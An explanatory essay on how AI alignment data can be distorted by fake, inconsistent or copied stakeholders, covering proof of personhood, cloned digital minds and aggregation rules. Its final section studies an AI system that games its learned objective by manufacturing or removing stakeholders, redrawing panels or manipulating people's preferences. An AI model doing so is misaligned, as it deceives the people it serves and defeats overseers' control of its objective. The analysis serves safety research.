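Filtering out unreliable respondents can change the result as much as adding fake ones. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two sets of human ratings made for AI alignment. In one, an annotator rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, and one rated two wordings of the same dangerous request 100 and 0.

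The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13.19 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did, so such inconsistency does not average out as random error mostly would. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from small groups, which they describe as typical of RLHF, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and ideological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers could not solve the problem simply by recruiting different kinds of people.

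It is unclear whether the filtered data would train a better model. Someone who rates the same request differently each time may have no real opinion on it, which is a reason to leave their answers out. But the filter moves the result towards stricter judgements, so the choice of cutoff partly determines the policy.

A consistency filter is also a poor defence against fake respondents. Gordon and his co-authors had three chatbots take their survey, and the chatbots did better than humans on nearly all measures of data quality. A developer who kept only the most consistent respondents might therefore remove confused people and keep the chatbots.

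### Why someone has to vouch for people

It is becoming harder to tell from an answer who wrote it, so many proposals check the respondent's identity instead. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), the computer scientist John Douceur argued in 2002 that preventing fake identities requires a trusted authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

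A system that knows its participants only through messages can ask each one to do work that takes computing power, such as solving a puzzle, but someone with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can do it under fifty names. The system would also have to test all the names at once, since one machine could otherwise solve the puzzles one after another. Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers fails once enough fakes have joined, because they can vouch for each other.

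The puzzles websites use to block bots have failed more simply, because both programs and paid people can solve them. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge of one widely used test with no more attempts than a person needs. By 2010, people were already solving such puzzles for others at about a dollar per thousand.

Reputation could also substitute for an authority, with the system giving more weight to participants whom others rate highly. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is safe from fake identities, though some asymmetric ones are. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on which participant is which. An attacker can invent a copy of every member and have the copies rate each other just as the originals do. The copy of the most trusted member must then get the same score as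 the original.

An asymmetric function can start from a few people whom the designers already trust and pass trust outwards along chains of ratings. No matter how many fakes someone connects through a single link to a real member, none of them can score higher than that link allows. This approach gives up anonymity, as did the voting rule with shrinking weights for newcomers, and the initially trusted people in effect become the authority.

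SybilGuard and SybilRank, two systems based on social networks, rely on honest people being well connected to each other and having few links to fakes. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks on the thinly connected edge of a network defeat such methods. New or isolated people are also on that edge, so a stricter system would probably exclude them.

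### Proof of personhood in 2026

Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each living person exactly one credential, which need not reveal their name. In the 60/40 example, a supporter of B who signed up under 21 extra names would still have only one vote if such a system worked perfectly.

World, a private company's project, scans people's irises so that they can prove to a website that they are unique humans without revealing who they are. By its own count, it has verified about 18 million people, roughly 0.2% of humanity. Another project, Idena, had all its members take a test at the same time instead of using biometrics, so that one person could not take it for several accounts in turn.

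Personhood credentials are a general design for systems like these. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential, and the holder can use cryptography to prove that they have it without identifying themselves. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so one person might appear five times on a stakeholder list that accepts credentials from five issuers. Porcelli classes the general design as a concept and framework that has not been deployed.

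European Union law requires every member state to offer residents a digital wallet holding identity data that is unique to each person within that state. In Porcelli's proposal, a person shows this data once to an issuer, which signs a limited number of tokens without being able to see them. The person then uses up one token at each website, and the token shows the site only that some person vouches for the visitor.

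The proposal has not been implemented. Limiting tokens per person depends on a wallet feature that restricts each person to one pseudonym at the issuer, and a version that gives everyone exactly one identity per site needs technology that nobody can yet deploy. The EU's rules for registering the organisations that may request wallet data apply only from 24 December 2026. An official age-verification app is closer to general use. In April 2026 the European Commission urged member states to make it available by the end of the year. The app can show that someone is old enough to use a website, but not that they have registered only once. As of December 2026, no system could give an AI developer one verified vote per person worldwide.

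### Real credentials in the wrong hands

Idena's experience shows that verifying that accounts belong to unique people does not stop one party from controlling many of them. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the project from its launch in 2019 to a crisis in 2022. Hidden pools of accounts formed soon after launch. Some pools were cooperative, but "puppeteers" controlled most of them and at best paid the members to prove periodically that they were unique people. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024), a forum summary of the work, reports that three entities controlled about 19% of accounts.

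A bloc of that size would overturn the 60/40 majority, even though every vote in it would belong to a real, verified person. If 19% of votes all go to B and the other 81% split 60 to 40 for A, B gets 51.4%.

The identity check in effect gave extra votes a market price. This is better than free names and may allow a rule with voting costs, but the price could be low because a person who doesn't care about an AI system's policy loses nothing by renting out their vote on it. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the guarantees of systems like World's hold only if people cannot resell or share the credential and automated agents cannot generate it. A related market already exists in surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts.

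An identity check can't distinguish someone who was coerced from someone who rented out their identity. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) lists coercion among the flaws of digital identity, along with theft, loss and exclusion. A polling booth keeps an employer or relative from watching how someone votes, but nothing comparable protects a person voting on a phone at home.

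Verified people can also hand the task to an AI. In a pilot study on Prolific, which checks its participants' identity documents, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting does not prove AI use, but Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34% said they had used AI on such questions. Porcelli's design deliberately lets a program act for its user. If forty of a hundred verified people paste in the same chatbot's opinion, that opinion gets forty votes, even though every credential is genuine and nobody has voted more than once.

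### Privacy, exclusion and the issuer

Stricter checks usually need more personal information. Unlike a password, an iris scan cannot be replaced, and websites that see the same wallet data can recognise a visitor and compare records. Porcelli cites a study of US states that require age checks, which found that one company serves over 60% of the sites that verify age. That company often asks for face photos, identity documents and the name of the site the person wants to visit. Porcelli's tokens would keep that information from the sites, but they do not hide the visitor's network address.

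Identity checks would still exclude people who lack the right documents or a suitable phone, and those who refuse to be scanned. A list restricted to holders of EU wallets would omit about 95% of the world's people. So even a check that removes every fake respondent can move the result away from what the affected population wants.

The issuer also becomes a target. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* raises this problem with the question "Who verifies the verifier?" A government that issues credentials could create them for invented people or deny them to opponents. Private tokens make invented people harder to detect, because a site can check only that a token is valid, not that a real person received it. Issuers could publish their enrollment totals, as Porcelli suggests, and outsiders could compare these with the population. That would expose a very large fraud but not a few thousand extra names,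 which could decide a close vote.

### Counting AI agents

Checking that each participant is a person doesn't work when the participants are AI agents. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, became popular in January 2026 and advertised 1.5 million of them. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that Wiz gained access to the site's database and found only about 17,000 human owners. They had an average of 88 agents each, which would have meant 88 votes each in a poll with one ballot per agent. Nothing limited how many agents a person could register, and the site could not tell an agent from a person running a script. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

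Fake identities are also a problem among AI agents that do business with each other. ERC-8004 is a system of public registries where anyone can list an AI agent and others can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied it on three blockchains and flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated fake identities. On two of the three, removing the flagged reviewers' reviews left more than three quarters of the rated agents with no valid reviews. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was under six cents. The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but this is hard to enforce because an owner can open another account.

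Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Web 4.0* why proof of personhood does not work for agents. Such proof relies on each person having one body, but anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. A harder test would not help, because if an agent passed it, its copies would too.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes tying agents to people instead. Each human would have one root credential, and every agent would be bound to the human it acts for. Under this scheme, Moltbook would have had at most 17,000 voters. That count is right as long as agents are tools, although human credentials would still have the problems of renting and delegation. But agents would have no votes of their own, so even a perfect identity system would exclude any that were minds with interests that deserve to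 count.

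## Should copies of a mind count as separate stakeholders?

If some digital minds deserve votes of their own, designers need to know whether a thousand copies of one mind count as a thousand stakeholders, as one, or as something in between.

### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

Wei Dai posed the problem in 2010 with a story set in 2045. The Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, is a week away from running coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what humanity would want on reflection. Dr. Evil has lost the race to build such an AI. He can make uploads, which are brains scanned and run as programs, but they are too slow to help him catch up.

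He reasons that the AI will give every human equal weight and that uploads surely count as human. If he uploaded himself and made a trillion copies, everyone else would have less than 1% of the weight (0.9% if nine billion other people are alive). He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one. Since the AI might count identical copies as one person, he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their information, so they barely fit.

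Giving everyone equal weight is a simplification of Yudkowsky's proposal, which also considers how strongly people hold their wishes. A trillion copies with the same strong wish would still dominate the result.

The same thing could happen by accident. One reader suggested a variant in which a scientist splits himself into trillions of copies, each examining a different hypothesis, and plans to merge them once one finds the answer. If the AI counts preferences while the copies are working, they will outvote the rest of humanity. A rule against copying in bad faith would not apply to him.

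Another reader doubted that the plan would work, because a trillion Dr. Evils would all want to be the one in charge. This rivalry might deter a man who wants power for himself, but not someone who wants a particular policy, since all the copies would want that policy too. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) notes that if an AI's goals do not refer to itself, its copies will all have the same motives.

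### Are the copies' claims real?

One reply was to accept the outcome. On this view, once most conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, it really is important to give him what he wants, and the problem is with the universe rather than the proposal.

This reply depends on whether a second copy adds a second set of experiences. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, a trillion running copies would have an enormous claim. Dr. Evil's copies, however, are stored in a compressed archive and are not running, so they experience nothing. At most they resemble people in a coma who could wake up, and he has room to decompress only a few hundred of them.

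The same reader added that letting Dr. Evil copy himself is bad because it harms every other existing person, which is a reason to stop him beforehand. Someone else proposed that the AI deter such copying by announcing in advance that it would destroy the copies of anyone who had made a trillion of them. A critic asked by what measure this would be an improvement, since the copies would make up 99% of any total that included them. The threat makes sense only from the point of view of the people who existed before the copying, and adopting that point of view assumes an answer to who counts.

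### Weighting minds by computation or experience

Another proposal was to weight each mind by the amount of computation it will use. Archived copies would then have no weight unless someone was going to run them, and splitting the same hardware among more, slower copies would not increase their total weight. But the AI's decision affects which minds will run, and therefore how much weight each one gets. The rule also favours whoever can afford the most hardware.

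In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among uploads, one participant asks whether an upload running at ten times human speed should get ten votes, since four years under the same government would feel like forty. Another replies that if uploads can buy speed, the proposal roughly means "more power to rich people".

Weighting minds by their hours of unique experience works better against Dr. Evil. Suppose the nine billion other people are 35 years old on average, which gives them 315 billion years of experience. If each copy has one minute of experience that no other copy shares, the trillion copies add only about two million years. To match the rest of humanity, each copy would need almost four months of separate life, and Dr. Evil's slow hardware could not run a trillion minds for that long. But a seventy-year-old human would get fourteen times the weight of a five-year-old,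 and a richer Dr. Evil could run the copies for longer.

### Restricting the list by birth, date or panel

Some replies would have excluded copies altogether, for example by counting only people born naturally. When someone asked about artificial wombs, a supporter of this rule said it should also exclude anyone born through IVF or with genetic modifications, but was unsure about fertility drugs. Bostrom and Shulman's proposed principle rules this out, because it gives two beings the same moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, however they came into existence. The IVF case supports their principle, since few people would deny someone a vote because of how they were conceived.

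Dai considered using the population at an earlier date, such as 2000. But he asked why it would be fair to favour the groups that had reproduced most between 1900 and 2000. If 1900 were used instead, he asked, how far back should one go? He also asked why Dr. Evil's population growth was less legitimate than the earlier population gains of various groups.

His questions show that no date is neutral, but an arbitrary date can still be safe. Nobody can now add people to the population of 2000, and hardly anyone before then had children in order to influence an AI. The drawback is that in 2045 the list would omit everyone under 45.

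Another reader suggested counting every human who could possibly exist, so Dr. Evil could not add any more. Dai replied that this requires a definition of a human mind. If designers choose a typical mind and count everything close enough to it, their choice determines the result. If they instead find the typical mind by averaging all existing humans, Dr. Evil's copies dominate the average.

The last suggestion was to let the extrapolated wishes of a few moral philosophers set the weights. They would probably treat the copies as one person, and Dr. Evil could not outvote them by copying himself. A critic asked who would choose the philosophers. Someone has to decide who counts before any system starts, so a panel is no worse than the alternatives in this respect. But a panel gives a handful of people control over everyone else's weight.

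### What the story counts against

Dai meant the story as evidence that preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, is seriously wrong. A critic objected that coherent extrapolated volition is not an ethical theory, although it might end up recommending one. Dai answered that both share two principles that Dr. Evil exploits. The first is to give people what they want, not what you think is good for them. The second is to give each individual equal weight when people want different things.

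The trick depends only on giving each individual equal weight, since copies can dominate a total of happiness just as they can dominate a vote. If the AI respected preferences but gave Dr. Evil and all his copies one share between them, he would gain nothing by copying himself. The story is therefore better evidence against giving equal weight to individuals who are easy to make than against satisfying preferences. One reader went further and concluded that any ethical theory that depends on counting people is probably doomed.

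### Voters who can be mass-produced

Shulman and Bostrom raise the same problem for ordinary politics. Digital minds could reproduce so quickly that they formed an enormous supermajority. Democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over welfare payments and property rights. In their later paper, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

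Their test for a new rule is whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, societies would probably limit births. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making people share their own voting power with their duplicates.

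Bostrom and Shulman think that equal moral status is compatible with unequal political power. Illegally mass-produced copies might have less power than similar minds with a different origin, which would reduce the incentive to make such copies. But this would penalize the copies, who did not break the law.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* counts the ability to reproduce quickly as one reason why digital minds could have superhuman claims. A critical post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that outnumbering humans does not give any individual digital mind a stronger claim than a human has. It also disputes that fairness requires the same basic income for everyone. Many countries pay extra benefits to disabled people because their needs are greater, and humans could receive more than digital minds for the same reason. Both points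 are right, but neither solves the problem with voting, because digital minds could form a majority even if none of them had a superhuman claim, and people with greater needs do not normally get extra votes.

Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise over resources could suit both sides. With 0.01% of the resources of a vastly richer economy, humans might be over 90% as well off as if they had everything. The hard part is ensuring that the majority keeps to the compromise. They suggest creating a supermajority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. Those minds would also be manufactured stakeholders, made to produce the result humans prefer. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that designing minds to consent may be wrong, and compare it to genetically engineering children to have particular loyalties.

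### Waiting periods and limits on division

In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) calls minds that can divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters". The name echoes Robert Nozick's utility monster, which enjoys cookies so much that maximising pleasure would mean giving it all of ours (*how robots and monsters might break*, 2015). Utility monsters are a problem for theories that add up benefits, while fission-fusion monsters are a problem for theories of individual rights, which need stable persons who can be counted. For example, if three people are to share a pie equally and one of them first divides in two, there are four shares, and that person has half the pie after merging again.

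*New in Draft* explains why denying rights to duplicates would be wrong. A scientist who hates housework could copy herself and keep the copy as a miserable homemaker. But if duplicates are full citizens, a wealthy "Robo-Elon" could make a million of them just in time to register for the November elections, or the day before a census.

One possible safeguard is a waiting period. Schwitzgebel considers seven years, a typical wait for immigrants who want citizenship, but thinks there could still be political chaos after a few elections. Another safeguard is to let each AI person divide only once a year. The population could still double every year, growing about a thousandfold in ten years.

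Suppose one of B's forty supporters in the 60/40 example is an AI that divides once a year, as do all its copies, and they all keep supporting B. There are 16 of them after four years and 32 after five, which gives B 31 extra votes when it needs only 21. If copies must wait seven years to vote, this happens after twelve years instead. A waiting period prevents people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards, but it only delays anyone willing to plan ahead.

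Some participants in *Ideas wanted* hoped that copies would develop their own opinions while they waited. Others replied that designers could make copies that never diverge, and that such copies would have an evolutionary advantage. A requirement that copies diverge by a certain percentage would be easy to cheat. If a government required copies to differ from the original so that they would vote differently, it might as well set the policy itself.

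The same discussion includes a proposal to punish illegal copying by transferring all of the copier's rights to the copy. A critic pointed out that before copying, the person has no reason to care which of the two keeps the rights.

Schwitzgebel also suggests designing AI people so that reproduction takes them as much time and as many resources as it takes humans. Existing institutions could then cope, although he notes that the AI people might find the limit needlessly restrictive. Every developer would also have to follow the rule, since the AI population of one that ignored it could outgrow all the rest.

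### When copies serve as evidence

If designers cannot limit copying, they could instead merge near-copies when they count votes. Whether that is reasonable depends on why they are counting people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

- **Extension:** They apply the developers' own preferences to cases that the developers have no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers described their InstructGPT models this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences".
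- **Evidence:** They help developers find something out, such as whether an answer is true or whether the community would find it offensive.
- **Authority:** They have some right to decide because they represent the public, like a "mini-legislature". For this, Coyne thinks they must be a random or representative sample, and the developers must probably have agreed to be bound by them.

Extra copies matter least under the extension model, because developers can overrule any annotator who gets the developers' preferences wrong. Under the evidence model, people's input counts based on what they say and how they know it, while under the authority model it counts based on who they are.

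For evidence, statisticians have a standard way to discount reports that are not independent. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have correlation r. If each error has variance v, the error of the average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. That is as accurate as an average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

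independent reports. The table shows how quickly correlation reduces the effective number.

| Reports | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

If any two copies of a mind share a fraction r of their error variance, then no number of copies counts as more than 1/r independent people. For example, if they share half of it, a million copies count as no more than two independent people.

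Schwitzgebel describes Robin Hanson's idea of making a thousand duplicates of yourself to decide whether to marry someone. If nine hundred reach the same conclusion, you would probably have reached it too after enough thought. But their agreement is much weaker evidence that the conclusion is right, because they all share your blind spots.

### Why identical reports are hard to interpret

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, studies the same problem in teams of AI agents. He calls a report an epistemic sybil if it adds no information to the reports already received, whoever wrote it and however original it sounds. In symbols, if Θ is the unknown fact, R the existing reports and Z the new one, then

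$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

where I is the amount of information that Z adds about Θ.

Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and two sources that are each right 70% of the time both say yes. If they are independent, the chance that the answer is yes is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If the second source copied the first, the chance is still 70%. The reports are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the reports can give the correct probability in both.

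Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read invented company memos and estimated revenue from the figures in them. He combined the estimates into ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. When he treated all estimates as independent, the ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates based on the same memo. The extra estimates made the ranges much narrower without making the combined estimate much more accurate. With 16 estimates, each based on a different memo, the same method produced ranges that contained the true value 93% of the time.

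Adjusting for the shared memo helped, but the agents also tended to make the same mistakes because they ran on the same model. Once Bara corrected for this too, the ranges were right 94% to 95% of the time for any number of reports. His estimates imply a total correlation of about 0.81, so the 32 reports gave only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

He also tried grouping reports by how similar their explanations were. Changing only the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while using four memos instead of one changed it by 0.04. Every similarity threshold had an error rate of at least 84%, either for merging reports from different memos or for separating reports from the same memo. The experiment used one model and deliberately artificial wording, so similarity may work better elsewhere. But it supports his advice to track where information came from rather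 than how alike the reports look, since a copy that has read a new document can add real evidence and a stranger who repeats an old one may add none.

### When voters have authority

The same discount is hard to justify for people who have a right to decide. Suppose the sixty supporters of A belong to one church and the forty supporters of B have nothing in common. If the designers apply the formula to votes, with r = 0.5 for the church members and r = 0 for the others, A gets about 2 votes and B gets 40. If r is 0.5 within every group that agrees, a group of 99 people gets only twice the weight of a single dissenter. One reader who replied to Dai compared this to an election in which a fringe movement has nearly as much influence as a major party.

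The church members may agree because they all learned their views from the same priest, so their agreement is weak evidence that A is the better policy. But each of them will have to live with the result, and sharing a source does not reduce anyone's stake in it. Under Coyne's authority model, a group's influence should reflect its size in the population.

Discounting voters for similarity also gives manufacturers a reason to vary their copies. At r = 0.5, a thousand copies of one of B's supporters have 2 votes between them. If the manufacturer can lower r to 0.04, they have about 24, which is enough for B to win. The manufacturer could keep each copy's opinion of A and B fixed while randomising its hobbies, memories and favourite colours. Dr. Evil did something similar when he gave every copy a unique experience.

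Measuring similarity only by political opinions would close this loophole, but it would discount real majorities even more heavily, because everyone who agrees would count as similar. Any cut-off above which similar voters are counted as one would also be arbitrary, because, as Schwitzgebel points out, exact duplication is one end of a continuum. At the other end are infants whose initial settings blend those of two parents, and in between are nearly grown minds picked from a library and modified.

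Merging can also make poor data look reliable, because developers often treat agreement among annotators as a sign of quality, and a thousand copies would agree almost perfectly. Coyne argues that checking for agreement suits the extension model and evidence about facts, but not authority or evidence about what the public wants, where we should expect real people to disagree.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a suitable model for each. A developer could then discount copies when asking whether an answer is medically correct, but not when asking the public how cautious the system should be. However, many questions combine fact and preference. Whether a response is harmful, for example, depends partly on its effects and partly on which effects people will accept.

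### Duplicated options

Similarity weighting works much better for options than for voters. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) uses it to stop near-duplicate responses from distorting RLHF. Standard RLHF ranks responses by their average win rate, so a response's rank can depend on which other responses are included. Suppose there are three responses, and A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 80%, while B beats C in 95%. A's average is 70% and B's is 67.5%. If someone adds a copy of C with one word changed, A's average rises to 73.3% but B's rises to 76.7%, so B now ranks first.

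Procaccia and colleagues' method gives less weight to responses that resemble others. If C and its near-copy share the weight of one response, the averages return to 70% and 67.5%. The researchers prove that adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the method's learned scores by as little as you like, provided the data reflect the population's true win rates. In a test with one prompt and language models as annotators, duplicates changed the scores much less than under standard RLHF.

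The method does not correct for duplicated annotators, because it receives only the comparisons and no information about who made them. Adding 21 supporters of B therefore still lowers A's share against B from 60% to just under 50%. Extending the same weights to annotators would bring back the difficulty with the church members, since two people who share one vote each lose half a vote. Two nearly identical responses can share one weight without anyone losing anything, because a response has no right to be counted.

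### Sharing a vote by descent

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators share their voting power with their copies. This avoids measuring similarity, because it depends only on who copied whom. If a supporter of B makes 21 copies, the 22 of them share one vote and B stays at 40. Making the copies more varied doesn't gain B any votes, and sixty unrelated people who agree keep all sixty votes. A participant in *Ideas wanted* adds that if copies start with the original's opinions, the result changes only when somebody changes their mind.

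The rule gets harder to defend as the copies become less alike. An AI that divides in two every year has 1,024 descendants after ten years, each with less than a thousandth of a vote, even though some may have spent years in different jobs and families. If a policy makes them suffer, each of the 1,024 suffers separately, but they share a single vote to oppose it. The participant would also apply the rule to human children, so in a family of two parents and four children, each person would have a third of a vote, which most people would reject. Exempting human children would be easier to defend as long as raising a child remains slow and expensive and parents can't predict how their children will vote.

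Designers would also need reliable records of descent. Bara warns that giving independent sources more influence gives people a reason to hide their connections. A company that copied a mind could present each copy as a new mind. A mind the company designed from scratch would have no vote at all, since it would have no original to share one with and companies don't have votes. Giving it a full vote would bring back Dr. Evil's opportunity whenever making a mind is cheaper and more predictable than raising a child.

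## What if the AI system itself can change who is counted?

An AI system that learns its aim from a list of stakeholders may be able to change that list if it can act before it finishes learning. It could then manufacture stakeholders, just as an outsider such as Dr. Evil could.

In the 60/40 example, suppose the system can carry out B completely, which scores 1.0, but A only partly, which scores 0.6. If it learns that the majority wants A, it can score at most 0.6. If it first adds 21 supporters of B, it learns that the majority wants B, by 61 to 60, and scores 1.0, even though none of the original hundred people has changed their mind.

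This is a feedback loop. The system's actions change the list, the aggregation rule turns the new list into a new objective, and the new objective scores the actions. A system that picks the highest-scoring plan will add the 21 supporters even if nobody designed it to favour B.

The system's incentive to add the 21 doesn't depend on B being the better choice. B does have the higher total here, since 40 people getting all of what they want adds up to 40, while 60 people getting 0.6 of it adds up to 36. But if the system could achieve 0.7 of A, the totals would be 42 for A and 40 for B, and adding the 21 would still raise the system's score from 0.7 to 1.0.

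In ordinary RLHF, developers collect comparisons first and train afterwards, so the model cannot recruit annotators during training. But when developers train each version on ratings from the previous version's users, each version can change who rates the next without any planning. Suppose a chatbot serves B's supporters better, and a tenth of A's remaining supporters stop using it each month. After four months, A's sixty supporters have fallen to 39, and B's forty are the majority of those still giving ratings.

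### Ways to change the list

A system with enough computing power could create minds by copying programs. It could also recruit existing people not yet on the list, for example by advertising where B is popular. It could get the same result by removing 21 supporters of A, perhaps without hurting anyone. Baum suggests that there may be reason to deny artificial minds standing if they are vulnerable enough to hacking. Under such a rule, a system could disqualify minds that support A by showing how to hack them.

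Choosing whom to ask may be easier still. If 60% of a large population prefers A and 40% prefers B, a random panel of eleven will have a majority for B about a quarter of the time. A system that can discard panels and redraw would need about four draws on average to get one that favours B, and each panel would look properly random.

The definition of a stakeholder can also give the system influence. Conitzer and colleagues start from the people an AI system will affect. But whom it affects depends on what it does, so a system could shrink the list by choosing a plan that affects only places where B is popular. People elsewhere might have preferred a plan that helped them too, but they would have no say because the chosen plan doesn't affect them.

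### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that would prevent a system from steering what it learns. They write h for a complete history of the system's actions and observations, and R for a reward function, which gives every history a score. A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) that R is the right objective after history h. The average objective after that history is

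$$e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

The process is unriggable if the expected value of this average does not depend on the system's policy π, its plan for choosing actions. Starting from any partial history $h_m$, and given the system's initial beliefs ξ about its environment,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

must be the same for every π. Otherwise the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right objective depends only on facts about the environment μ, which the system can discover but not decide. Formally, there must be a fixed rule η that gives the probability of each objective in each possible environment, such that

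$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the properties with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as an objective. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because choosing a parent means choosing the objective.
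- If the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Both choices give a 50% chance of "banker", but when the parents disagree, the child's choice settles the objective.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because evidence can make the system more certain about its environment, but its later beliefs will on average equal its present ones, whatever it plans to do. The converse holds only in a limited sense. For every unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average objectives, and therefore the same best policy, if they are allowed to enlarge the set of possible environments. The constructed process can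 involve strange objectives, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

They also prove that a system with an unriggable process never "sacrifices reward with certainty", meaning that its best policy is never sure to do worse than some other policy under every objective it might learn. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its objectives would make the best policy do this. (The relabelling must preserve weighted averages of objectives.)

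The stakeholder list in the example is riggable, since adding nobody leads to A and adding 21 people leads to B. It can also produce a certain sacrifice without any relabelling. Suppose creating the 21 uses resources and costs 0.1 under either objective:

| Plan | Score under A | Score under B | Objective learned | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add nobody, pursue A | 0.6 | 0 | A | 0.6 |
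| Add nobody, pursue B | 0 | 1.0 | A | 0 |
| Add 21, pursue B | −0.1 | 0.9 | B | 0.9 |

The system picks the last plan, although pursuing B without adding anyone scores higher under both A and B. It spends resources on adding 21 minds only to change the objective it is scored on.

Making the list unriggable is not always enough. Suppose policies A and B are equally likely to have the original majority, and the policy that majority wants is always the harder one, so the system would score 0.6 on it and 1.0 on the other. Before the count, the system can start a program that will add 21 supporters to whichever side has fewer. The chance of ending up with A is 50% with or without the program, so the process is unriggable. But with the program running, the original minority always wins and the system always scores 1.0. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar case in chess, where a system arranges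 to be rewarded for losing.

They tested the parent example in a small simulated grid, where an agent learned by trial and error to collect money or a stethoscope. When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her, because its objective changed only when it heard her answer. It earned 9.5 this way, but would have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. This scored −0.1 under the doctor's objective, where 0.9 was possible.

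A system could avoid counting its stakeholders for the same reason. Suppose it cannot add stakeholders, knows that A has the majority, and can achieve only 0.4 of A. If its objective is an equal mix of A and B until it counts, it scores 0.5 by pursuing B without counting, which is more than the 0.4 it could score after counting.

An uninfluenceable process stops the system only from influencing which objective it learns. If the system learns from a fixed list of stakeholders that it should follow the total principle, it can still raise its score by creating minds.

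### Changing people's minds instead

A system could also make B win by persuading eleven of A's supporters to switch, which would give B 51 votes to 49. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of influence on a single person. In one of its examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is positive after three theories.

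They define influence by comparing how someone's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. By this test, adding 21 people influences none of the original hundred. We can ask whether Bob's earlier self would have objected to the change, but the 21 new people have no earlier selves. A safeguard that monitors each person for manipulation would therefore miss the additions.

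The additions do show up as a change in preference if we treat the whole group as one person who switches from preferring A to preferring B. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to groups this way but don't develop the extension. They compare eight objectives for a system that can influence a person, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or restricts the system so much that it often can't do anything. Several of the eight closely resemble proposals for protecting a stakeholder list.

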